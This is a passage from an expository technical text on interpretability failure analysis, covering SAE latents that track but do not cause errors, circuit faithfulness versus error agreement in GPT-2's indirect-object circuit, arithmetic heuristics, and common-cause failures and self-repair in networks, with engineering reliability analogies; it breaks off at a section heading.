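An analyst should check that a feature affects later components before concluding that they misuse it. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for latents that were more active when GPT-2 failed to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The latent most strongly linked to failure had a label about cryptographic keys. It was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object, compared with 19 of the other 255.

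When the researchers removed the latent's contribution, the number of correct answers on the 45 prompts fell from three to two, so the test did not show that the latent was disrupting the task. The latent may have been a by-product of reading the word "keys", several latents may have shared the effect, or the damage may have happened in an earlier layer. When the researchers repeated the analysis on four new sets of prompts, "the keys" still caused many failures, but a different latent ranked highest each time.

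Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why a latent can track a behaviour without affecting it. Researchers usually find latents for a behaviour by scoring how their activity varies with it, using measures such as correlations or probe weights. Suppose two activations, x₁ and x₂, are equal on every ordinary text, and the model's output depends only on x₂. Both correlate perfectly with the output. A probe that reads x₁ predicts that raising x₁ by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the actual effect is zero. Ordinary text can't reveal the difference because x₁ and x₂ never vary separately, but an intervention that changes only one of them can.

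Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction along which the observed texts never vary, then no score computed from those texts can determine the size or even the sign of its effect. They instead estimate the effect from the model's gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as each activation changes. For an intervention that adds Δ(x) to the activations x, the estimate is the average over texts of

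Δ(x)·∇F(x)

where F is the log-probability of the answer and ∇F is its gradient. One backward pass through the model per text is enough to compute it.

The researchers tested this on four pairs of models and SAEs, with tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For latents chosen by a standard discovery method, the gradient estimate was typically 3–5% as large as the effect implied by a probe. Small steering experiments closely matched the gradient estimate. When ablating a latent changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17–35%. The probe scored below chance partly because it read only the last token. It therefore predicted no effect for latents active only on earlier tokens, and the researchers counted these predictions as wrong.

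In one example, Gemma 2 gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that the discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, so that latent had been lowering the probability of the right answer. An analyst who examined only the top-ranked latents would have missed it.

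The gradient describes only small changes. When the researchers steered at five times a latent's highest observed activation, most gradient estimates were off by more than half, so an engineer who plans a large intervention has to test it at full strength.

Other work also finds that the latents that best detect a concept often control it poorly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each latent an input score, which measures how well its activity matches the tokens associated with it, and an output score, which measures how well those tokens match its effect on the model's text. Latents with high output scores steered the model much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly found that choosing the latents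 with the highest statistical scores was not the best way to steer.

The same caution applies to a medical study that seems to show misuse on a large scale. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model 400 patient cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged only 65 of the 144 (45%). A probe on its activations ranked a random hazard above a random harmless case 98% of the time. Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-point gap between knowledge and action, but the two percentages measure different things. The probe's task was also easier than it appears, because doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell doctor-written cases from real messages would score about 83%.

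Setting the 20 latents most associated with hazards to their average values on correctly flagged cases changed none of the model's 144 decisions on hazards. The later layers may not have used the information, but the SAE is also a likely cause. The researchers trained it on only these 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 latents were active on each token, so 20 of them may have carried very little of the information. At high strength, adding a direction computed from the raw activations corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards, but it also made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had detected.

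For the eight unexplained threats, the earlier ablation recorded only whether the model declined, which it never did. Measuring the *probability* of declining, and strengthening the probed direction as well as removing it, would help separate the three kinds of misuse:

| Kind of misuse | Effect of removing the feature | Effect of strengthening it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | No change | No change |
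| Outweighed | Declining becomes less likely | Declining becomes more likely |
| Acted on wrongly | Declining becomes more likely | Declining becomes less likely |

The first row is the hardest to establish, because other components may compensate when the researcher removes the feature, and because the probed direction may not be the one the model uses. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) answers a similar objection about models playing games by showing that the gap between their beliefs and their actions also appeared when they stated their beliefs in words, so it did not depend on a probe having found the right direction. An analyst could ask the model whether each of the eight messages is a threat. If it says yes and still polishes the message when asked to, it can recognise the threat, although its threat feature may have been active only when it was answering the question.

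## What does it mean for a whole circuit to fail?

When a model gives a wrong answer on a task for which researchers have proposed a circuit, there are three possible explanations:

- *Wrong output*: the circuit produces the wrong answer, and the model gives that answer.
- *Override*: the circuit produces the right answer, but the rest of the model outweighs it.
- *Misidentification*: the proposed circuit is not the mechanism the model uses, or is only part of it.

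In the press, wrong output would be a control circuit that keeps the motor running after the operator pushes the stop button. In an override, the control circuit would work, but somebody would also have wired the motor directly to the mains. Misidentification would be using the circuit diagram for a different press.

Researchers can run a proposed circuit alone by ablating everything outside it. If the circuit then gives the same wrong answer as the full model, the most likely explanation is that the circuit itself produced the wrong output. If it gives the right answer, the rest of the model may have overridden the circuit, or researchers may have misidentified it, and telling these apart takes further experiments. The best-known circuit in a language model, which performs a task called indirect object identification, is a good test case.

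### The indirect object circuit

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". John is the subject and his name appears twice, while Mary is the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and it gave the indirect object's name a higher probability than the subject's 99.3% of the time.

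An attention head computes a *query* at the current token and a *key* at each token up to that point. It copies information mainly from the tokens whose keys best match the query. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads that finds the names, rules out the repeated one and outputs the other:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, just after the first "John", that "John" came before |
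| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared already |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition by using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Change the name movers' queries so that they avoid "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and make it more likely as the next word |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names and make them less likely |
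| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers are ablated |

The negative name movers lower the logit of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which limits its loss when it is wrong.

The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model rules out repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the middle of each passage that named Mary again, such as one saying she had a good day. The model gave the subject's name a higher probability than the correct name in 23.4% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. The rate was only 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that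 they do not fully understand how the model processes them.

### What faithfulness scores measure

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three different names. The averages keep information about grammar but not about which name is repeated. They measured the right name's lead, which is its score minus the subject's score just before the model converts scores into probabilities. The model's average lead was 3.56, and the circuit's differed by 0.46, or 13%. The circuit therefore had a *faithfulness* of 87%.

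Later studies often subtract the lead that remains when researchers ablate everything:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m_M − m_∅)

Here m_C is the circuit's average lead, m_M is the model's, and m_∅ is the lead with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit's average lead equals the model's.

Because F compares average leads, a circuit can score nearly perfectly without reproducing any of the model's errors. Suppose a model has a lead of 4 on 991 prompts and −1 on the other 9, where it gives the wrong name. A circuit also has a lead of 4 on the 991 prompts, but its lead on the other 9 is +1, so it gives the right name. The circuit's average lead is 3.973 and the model's is 3.955, so if m_∅ is zero, F is 1.005.

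The score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the indirect object circuit with small changes in method. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score, sometimes well above 100%. Replacing the ablated activations with ones from another prompt, instead of with averages, generally lowered it. Even with one method, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

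Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting the other components to zero tests whether the circuit can produce a name at all, while setting them to their average values takes it as given that the output will be a name and tests only which name the circuit produces.

### The model's 884 errors

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, examined the errors separately. They gave GPT-2 small 100,000 prompts and counted an error whenever the model preferred the subject's name to the indirect object's. There were 884 errors. For each circuit they then calculated two figures:

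- *Correct agreement* is the share of the model's correct answers on which the circuit gives the same answer.
- *Error agreement* is the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

The error rate depends on what counts as an error. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any continuation other than the right name as a failure and found an error rate of about 20% for the same model. A model that continues "John gave the keys to" with "the" fails their test, but may still assign "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

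Zhang and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' circuit and three that automated methods had found. ACDC removes a connection if doing so barely changes the output, EAP-IG estimates the importance of connections from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which ones to keep. With averages as the replacement values (mean ablation), the results were:

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness (F) | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
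|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Only two answers are possible, so a circuit that does not reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right name. Choosing between them at random would reproduce half of the errors, more than any of these circuits did. The automated methods did poorly even though their objective was to match the model's whole output distribution, including its mistakes.

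Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, which raised average error agreement from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered correct agreement from 98.7% to 91.0%. Because errors are so rare, on 100,000 prompts this would mean reproducing about 245 more errors but about 7,600 fewer correct answers. Taking replacement values from prompts that the model gets wrong also raised error agreement, but adding a constant to the subject's score worked at least as well.

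### Are the errors just close calls?

A model's errors may occur mostly where the two names have similar scores. A small circuit leaves out many minor influences, which could change the answer when the scores are close but not when they are far apart. Low agreement on errors would then mostly reflect close scores rather than anything specific to errors.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired 805 of the 884 errors with correct answers for which the model's two scores were about equally far apart. In these pairs, Wang and colleagues' circuit still agreed with 94.9% of the correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors. For the EAP-IG circuit, the gap narrowed from 57 to 40 percentage points. Small differences between the two scores therefore explain some of the gap for the EAP-IG circuit and very little of it for Wang and colleagues' circuit.

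On some other tasks, matching removed the gap. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with 80.0% of all the model's correct answers. It agreed with only 46.7% of the matched correct answers, compared with 54.9% of the errors. But for Gemma 2 on an easier set of questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at three circuit sizes.

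One circuit reproduced errors well without any matching. It was found in a model with only four layers, which completed the documentation of Python functions and was wrong 35% of the time. Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers, even though reproducing an error meant picking the same wrong answer out of 14 candidates. The many errors among the examples used to find this circuit may have helped, but having many errors is not always enough. Errors made up 38% of the examples for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, and a circuit with 1% of the connections still matched 80.3% of correct answers but only 54.4% of errors.

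A small gap is not always a good sign. For a hand-built circuit on the Python task, changing the ablation method cut the gap from 41 to 8 points, mainly because correct agreement fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that agreement on a single prompt is very weak evidence that a circuit and a model use the same algorithm. A larger, better circuit can by chance match the model less closely on that prompt than a smaller, worse one. The share of several hundred errors that a circuit reproduces is less affected by chance.

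### Restoring the missing errors

Zhang and colleagues next looked for what Wang and colleagues' circuit had left out. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each a single head at one token position, such as the end of the prompt. The search rewarded error agreement and penalised both a loss of correct agreement and a larger circuit. It selected 63 additions.

The model got 225 of 26,000 new prompts wrong. Extending the circuit raised the share of these errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, or 137 more errors. On the prompts the model got right, the circuit's agreement with the model fell from 99.34% to 98.93%, a loss of 106 prompts.

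Two controls suggest that the choice of additions mattered. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, so restoring almost any heads helps a little. Adding a constant to the subject's score, with the same loss of correct answers, reproduced only 20.4%. The improvement also persisted when the researchers used activations from other prompts instead of averages. Agreement on errors rose from 40.9% to 60.9%, and agreement on correct answers rose from 91.4% to 97.7%. However, on another 5,200 prompts with mean ablation, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, exceeding the 0.5-point limit used in the search.

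The extended circuit still does not reliably predict when the model will fail. It reproduces 169 of the model's errors, but it also gives the wrong name on about 276 prompts that the model answers correctly.

The researchers then traced how the additions produced the 137 recovered errors. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives a bone to someone. The right answer is "Sara", but the model ranks "Courtney" higher. Information about the bone changes the information that the S-inhibition heads take from the second "Courtney". Their altered output changes the name movers' queries, so the name movers copy "Courtney".

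To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues patched only the change in the inhibition signal into the original circuit's name-mover queries. This reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. In another test, they replaced what the added heads read from the object with information from the word "snack". The extended circuit then gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this with the inhibition signal held fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. The object therefore acts largely, but not only, through the inhibition heads. The experiments do not show which property of the object matters.

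The additions also restored five heads in the model's first layer. These heads help determine the key at the right name, which the name movers match their queries against to find that name. Patching in only the changed keys at the right name reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. The other change reproduced 120, so at least 18 errors can arise from either change alone.

### Wrong output, override or misidentification?

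The patching results are evidence against override for most of the recovered errors. The circuit's own heads push the output toward the wrong name when they receive the altered inhibition signal, so no outside component has to override them. In the press, the equivalent would be a relay that stays closed because a wire missing from the diagram carries stray current to its coil. Replacing the relay would not help, because it is responding correctly to the current.

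The original circuit was therefore incomplete, which is a mild form of misidentification. Once researchers add the missing inputs, the same errors count as wrong outputs of the larger circuit. Where they draw the circuit's boundary also determines what counts as an override. Wang and colleagues included the negative name movers, so any error caused by those heads is a wrong output, but it would look like an override if they had left those heads out. The 56 errors that the extended circuit does not reproduce could have any of the three explanations.

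Other work suggests that researchers may misidentify circuits in more serious ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains that researchers often call a circuit faithful if it is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. These conditions are hard to meet strictly, partly because models often have several routes to the same result.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports two circuits in GPT-2 that each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits. Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one of many valid ways to perform the task within the model.

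However, the search rewarded circuits for working alone, and working alone does not show that the model relies on them in ordinary use. Removing the smaller circuit left 93% of the larger one's connections in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the rest of the model interferes with the larger circuit.

A circuit can also matter to a task without being specific to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks, including indirect object identification, in five newer models. With one of two discovery methods, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, largely because the circuits shared components. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific but varied so much between prompts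 that it was hard to speak of one circuit for a task.

### Arithmetic and weak support

When a model gets arithmetic wrong, the components responsible may be the same ones that produce right answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how several language models, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that the models rely on many neurons that each apply a partial rule, or heuristic, rather than on a single procedure like the column subtraction taught in schools. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each slightly raises the score of the right answer, 158, and together they usually give it the highest score.

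Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the model were enough for high faithfulness, and that 91% of these neurons fitted a recognisable heuristic. When they removed all the neurons of one heuristic, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts where that heuristic applied. The other heuristics were often enough to give the right answer.

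The model might make mistakes because too few heuristics apply to a problem, or because the ones that apply support the right answer too weakly. The researchers compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. More heuristic neurons applied, on average, when the model was wrong, which counts against the first explanation. Their total support for the right answer was slightly lower in those cases, which favours the second. This is modest evidence, because the samples were small and the comparison did not test whether adding support would correct the mistakes.

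In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) did try to correct mistakes. The same Llama model solved 96.9% of a set of multiplications when they were written as Python code, but only 75.4% when they were written in symbols and 65.3% when they were written as word problems. The researchers identified neurons that were important in all three formats and copied their activations from a run where the model answered correctly into a run where it got the same problem wrong. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying those of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

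Naganna and colleagues conclude that most of these failures occur because activations differ within one shared circuit, not because the model uses different circuits. But the copied activations come from layers where the model is already computing the answer, so they may just carry the right answer into the failing run. The neurons could have been responding normally to poor information from earlier layers, much as the name movers responded to an altered inhibition signal.

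Weak support is a failure of one part only if that part has its own requirement and doesn't meet it. Suppose an analyst requires a neuron to be active whenever the first number is even. If it is inactive on "226 − 68 =", that neuron has failed. But if every neuron follows its rule and 156 still gets more total support than 158, the group has failed even though no single neuron has, as with the three heaters on one fuse.

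An analyst could instead try to set a minimum contribution for each part, but *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests why one fixed minimum may not work. The paper examines how a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters adds three ten-digit numbers. A shorter sum, 123 + 392 + 136, illustrates the idea. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and the rest, 23 + 92 + 36, adds up to 151, or 1.51 hundreds. The carry is therefore 1, and the hundreds digit of the answer is 6.

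Wen and colleagues found that the model seems to represent a continuous quantity, such as 1.51, and then round it down to get the carry. An overestimate of 0.03 doesn't change the carry at 1.51, but at 1.98 it raises the carry from 1 to 2 and makes the digit one too high. The researchers describe this inaccuracy as random noise, although a fixed model would repeat it whenever it received the same input. When the model answered wrongly, probes could often still read the correct digit from its activations.

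### A circuit defined by its successes

Researchers usually find and test circuits mostly on prompts that the model answers correctly. Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by averages over prompts that the model almost always answered correctly, while Nikankin and colleagues and Naganna and colleagues used only correct answers to find their circuits. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain an ability. The resulting circuit resembles the idealised algorithm M, which described how a network compares shapes but left out the network's one exception.

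The indirect object circuit's function is to output the indirect object's name, so it fails if it outputs the subject's name instead. But when the rest of the model is mean-ablated, the circuit gives the right name on about 85% of the prompts that the full model gets wrong. Most of the model's errors on this task are therefore not failures of the circuit as drawn. The circuit omits the components that cause those errors, which are what failure analysis most needs. Until researchers add those components, the circuit's only failure modes are the errors it does reproduce and perhaps those on prompts that repeat both names.

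The arithmetic circuits may be different, since weak support can come from neurons they already contain. But Nikankin and colleagues measured that support in the full model, so their comparison does not show whether the circuit alone would make the same mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting correct agreement and error agreement separately, across several circuit sizes. They treat error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient test, because a circuit can match an error for the wrong reason. In their case study, adding a constant to the subject's score reproduced about a fifth of the errors, although the constant contains no information about why the model made them.

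## Do features and circuits fail independently?

Engineers doing an FMEA trace one failure at a time partly to limit the work. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so if each could fail in only one way, there would be 144 single failures to trace, 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Another reason is that simultaneous failures should be rare. If two relays each fail to open once in 1,000 operations, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million operations.

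Looking at single failures also finds the weaknesses that engineers most want to remove. The Department of Defense calls an item a *single failure point* if its failure would make the system fail and no redundancy or alternative procedure compensates for it. The usual remedy is to add a second part that can do the same job, such as another relay in series with the first in the press. But the *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a British reliability guide, lists as a limitation that the method can only analyse single failures.

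### Common causes

The two relays in the press may not be independent, because a current surge could weld both shut at once. This would be a common-cause failure, which Čepin describes in *Common Cause Failures* as one where a shared root cause directly leaves two or more components faulty at the same time. Zio (2025) distinguishes it from a cascading failure, in which one component's failure increases the load on the others, as in the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. Engineers have studied common-cause failures for almost fifty years without agreeing on a definition, but Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that all such failures involve positive dependence, meaning the parts fail together more often than they would by chance.

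An FMEA can easily miss the surge. The analyst may list it as a possible cause in each relay's row, but will record no effect on the press in either row, because the analyst fills in each one assuming that the other relay still opens. Adding more relays would not solve the problem because, as the NASA report *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* explains, redundancy cannot bring the total probability of failure below the probability of the common cause.

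In a network, the most obvious common cause is the input. A latent is a fixed function, so whether two latents fail together depends only on which text arrives. If w₁(x) and w₂(x) are 1 on the texts where each latent is wrong and 0 elsewhere, the probability that both are wrong is

Σ p(x)·w₁(x)·w₂(x)

This equals the product of the two separate probabilities only if their errors overlap exactly as much as chance would predict.

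The difference can be large. In an example with invented numbers, an operator has two threat detectors, and a threat gets through only if both miss it. Threats written in slang make up 2% of the total. Within each kind of threat, the detectors' misses are independent.

| | Threats in slang (2%) | Other threats (98%) | All threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One given detector misses | 50% | 0.1% | 1.098% |
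| Both detectors miss | 25% | 0.0001% | 0.5001% |

Multiplying 1.098% by itself gives 0.012%, or about one threat in 8,300. The true figure is one in 200, which is 41 times as high. A third detector with the same weakness would widen the gap, because the product would fall to one in 755,000 but the true figure only to one in 400. If all the detectors missed the same half of the slang threats, about 1% of threats would get through however many detectors the operator added.

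Copies of a model are the extreme case. Their weights are identical, so w₁ and w₂ are too, and the probability that both copies are wrong on an input equals the probability that one is. Running three copies and taking a vote protects against a bit flip in one of them, but not against a systematic failure. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao et al., 2022), a paper on software in digital control systems, points out that a common-cause failure needs a coupling mechanism as well as a shared cause. Two copies contain the same faults and are coupled when they get the same input, but they need not fail at the same time when they handle different conversations.

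Superposition can also cause several features to fail together. Suppose ten features each have a threshold of 1, and an eleventh overlaps with all of them by 0.1. If an unusual text drives the eleventh to a strength of 15, it adds 1.5 to each of the ten readings, and all ten become spuriously active. One failure can also make others less likely. In a TopK SAE, a spurious activation takes one of the k places, which leaves less room for other spurious activations but may also push out a latent that should be active.

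### Circuits with the same components

Two circuits can also fail together because they contain the same parts. Li and Subramani compared circuits for addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice task about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For every prompt, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest importance scores. A part belonged to a task's circuit if they had selected it on at least half of the prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the parts, and once with individual neurons. These are the results for the EAP-IG method:

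| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's selected parts that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Average overlap between the circuits for two tasks | 56% | Near zero for most pairs |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Heads and MLPs give an analyst a consistent list of parts, but the list is much the same for every task. Neurons give a list that is more specific to the task but less consistent. In Gemma 2, SAE latents were only slightly more consistent than neurons and about as task-specific, so they offered little compromise between the two.

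Some of the overlap between circuits for different tasks comes from the method used to find them. EAP-IG tends to select MLPs, which made up more than 90% of the circuits in the two Gemma models. A different method found circuits that shared only 23% of their components with the EAP-IG circuits for the same task. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped more than that.

Two circuits can also share a component without sharing a fault. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were whole MLPs, each with thousands of neurons. Ablating one of these MLPs removes everything it does, whereas a misfire on a particular text may involve a handful of neurons that matter to only one task. Li and Subramani suggest superposition as one explanation for the overlap, because two tasks that use different features in the same MLP will both appear to depend on it. A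 shared component is therefore a good place to look for common causes, but finding one still requires checking whether the same fault damages both tasks.

### Compensation inside the model

Dependence can also make a failure less harmful. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three name movers in the indirect object circuit, and the right name's average lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backup name movers roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

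When one layer of a model is disrupted, later layers can partly compensate, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, which lowered the score of the model's preferred answer. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. A later attention layer often contributed more to the score than before, and later MLPs that normally lower it did so less.

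This model was trained without dropout, one suspected cause of the effect. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which favors networks with backup components. McGrath and colleagues found the effect puzzling because it protects the model against a kind of damage that never occurs in use. They speculate that training itself may occasionally break components, which would make backups useful during training.

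Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, though it sometimes more than made up for the missing head. They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size, rather than to a backup component. Removing a head usually makes the activation vector shorter, so the rescaling strengthens everything that remains, including other components' support for the right token.

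They traced another portion to neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The neuron has only stopped subtracting, but it looks as if something has made up for most of the loss.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is how self-repair works in general. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the verdict. They then varied the strength of these neurons' signal, λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. The contribution E of a later part to the right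 verdict was roughly

E = c + γλ

where c and γ are constants for that part. (The constant c can differ between true and false statements.) Suppose c is 0.5 and γ is −2. In normal use the part contributes −1.5, so it opposes the right verdict. When λ falls to 0, it contributes +0.5. A researcher who compared only these two states might conclude that a backup had switched on.

A true backup would stay flat until the signal was weak enough and then rise, whereas a part that always opposes the signal should give a straight line. Of the 81 parts that the key neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at values in between fairly well. This is good evidence that parts of the model always oppose the signal in a true-or-false task, but it is less clear how far the finding extends. In the indirect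 object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the pattern, all with negative slopes.

Gong and colleagues describe the backup name movers as dormant, but their measurements fit a gradual response at least as well. The backups were already contributing 0.57 before the ablation, and their response grew as the researchers removed more of the name movers. The backups may be like the spring in a relay, which pulls against the coil the whole time rather than activating when the current stops.

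Even a genuine backup protects only against failures it does not share. Rushing and Nanda found that backup name movers start copying names when they receive the input that the main name movers normally get, which suggests that both respond to the same signal. If that signal is wrong, the backups will probably repeat the mistake. The backup heads were in place for all 884 errors that GPT-2 small made on this task.

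### Causes that single tests miss

Redundancy also makes it harder to find the parts that matter. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. If we test the causes by removing one at a time, neither rock seems to make a difference, because the bottle still breaks. Philosophers call such an effect *overdetermined*.

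The same thing could happen in a network. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1, and a later component outputs their sum, capped at 1. Ablating either neuron alone leaves the output at 1, and ablating both reduces it to 0. An FMEA would record "no effect" for each neuron. That is correct for single failures, but an analyst might then drop both neurons from the list of parts. A network has no wiring diagram like the press's to prevent that mistake.

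Mueller classes backup heads as preemption, a slightly different case in which one cause prevents another from acting. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it just before Billy's arrives, so Billy's rock matters only if Suzy does not throw. Mueller concedes that researchers had found preemption in large language models but not yet simultaneous overdetermination. Usually the effects of several causes add up, so a test can detect each one's contribution.

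Testing every combination would catch both cases, but there are far too many. Mueller recommends searching over groups of components, using more varied data, and activating components that are normally inactive as well as ablating active ones. Gong and colleagues look for backups with fewer tests. They measure the effect of ablating each component in the intact model and again after removing the main components, then rank the components by how much the effect grows. In the example, the effect of ablating either neuron grows from 0 to 1 once the other is removed.

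On the indirect object task, this method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, versus 67% for the best method using only the intact model. Some backups are provably impossible to find without removing something first, because measurements of each component in the intact model cannot distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The method depends on removing the right parts. When other groups of three heads were removed instead, causing similar damage, it did no better than chance.

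### Is ablation a fair simulation of failure?

Most of this evidence comes from ablation, but an ablated part may behave very differently from one that has misfired. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can produce internal states that no input could produce, and that a model may then behave erratically because it never encountered such states in training. Some self-repair may be a by-product of this erratic behaviour. Mueller mentions a pair of neurons whose joint values always lie on a circle. Replacing both values with their averages puts them at the centre, where they would never normally lie.

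Setting a neuron to zero can be even more misleading. Suppose its value is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. Both values are 1 away from the neutral value of 5, but zero is 5 away, in the direction of "false". A researcher who meant to remove the signal has instead sent the "false" signal at five times its normal strength. In the notation of Ahmad and colleagues, this is λ = −5, far outside the range from −1 to 1 in which they trust their straight line. Replacing the neuron's value with its average over many statements is neutral overall, but it can still be a large change relative to the signal for a pair of statements on which the neuron's values are close together.

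A better simulation would give the part a value it takes when it really misfires, for example by patching in its activation from a text that causes the misfire. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they patched the altered inhibition signal into the name movers.

Ablating a single feature leaves the rest of the model in the state produced by the original text. If slang causes the "threat of violence" feature to fail to activate on a message, it may also weaken the features for insults and extortion. A researcher who ablates only the threat feature on a plainly worded message leaves those other features intact, and they may be enough to make the model refuse. The researcher could then conclude that the failure is harmless, although the model might comply with the same threat in slang.

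Ablation assumes that only one part fails at a time. If the replacement value is realistic, it can show what happens when a given part fails and nothing else does, as in an FMEA. It cannot show how often parts fail together. To measure that, an analyst has to run the intact model on difficult inputs and count the misfires that occur on the same text.

### Misfires that never reach the output

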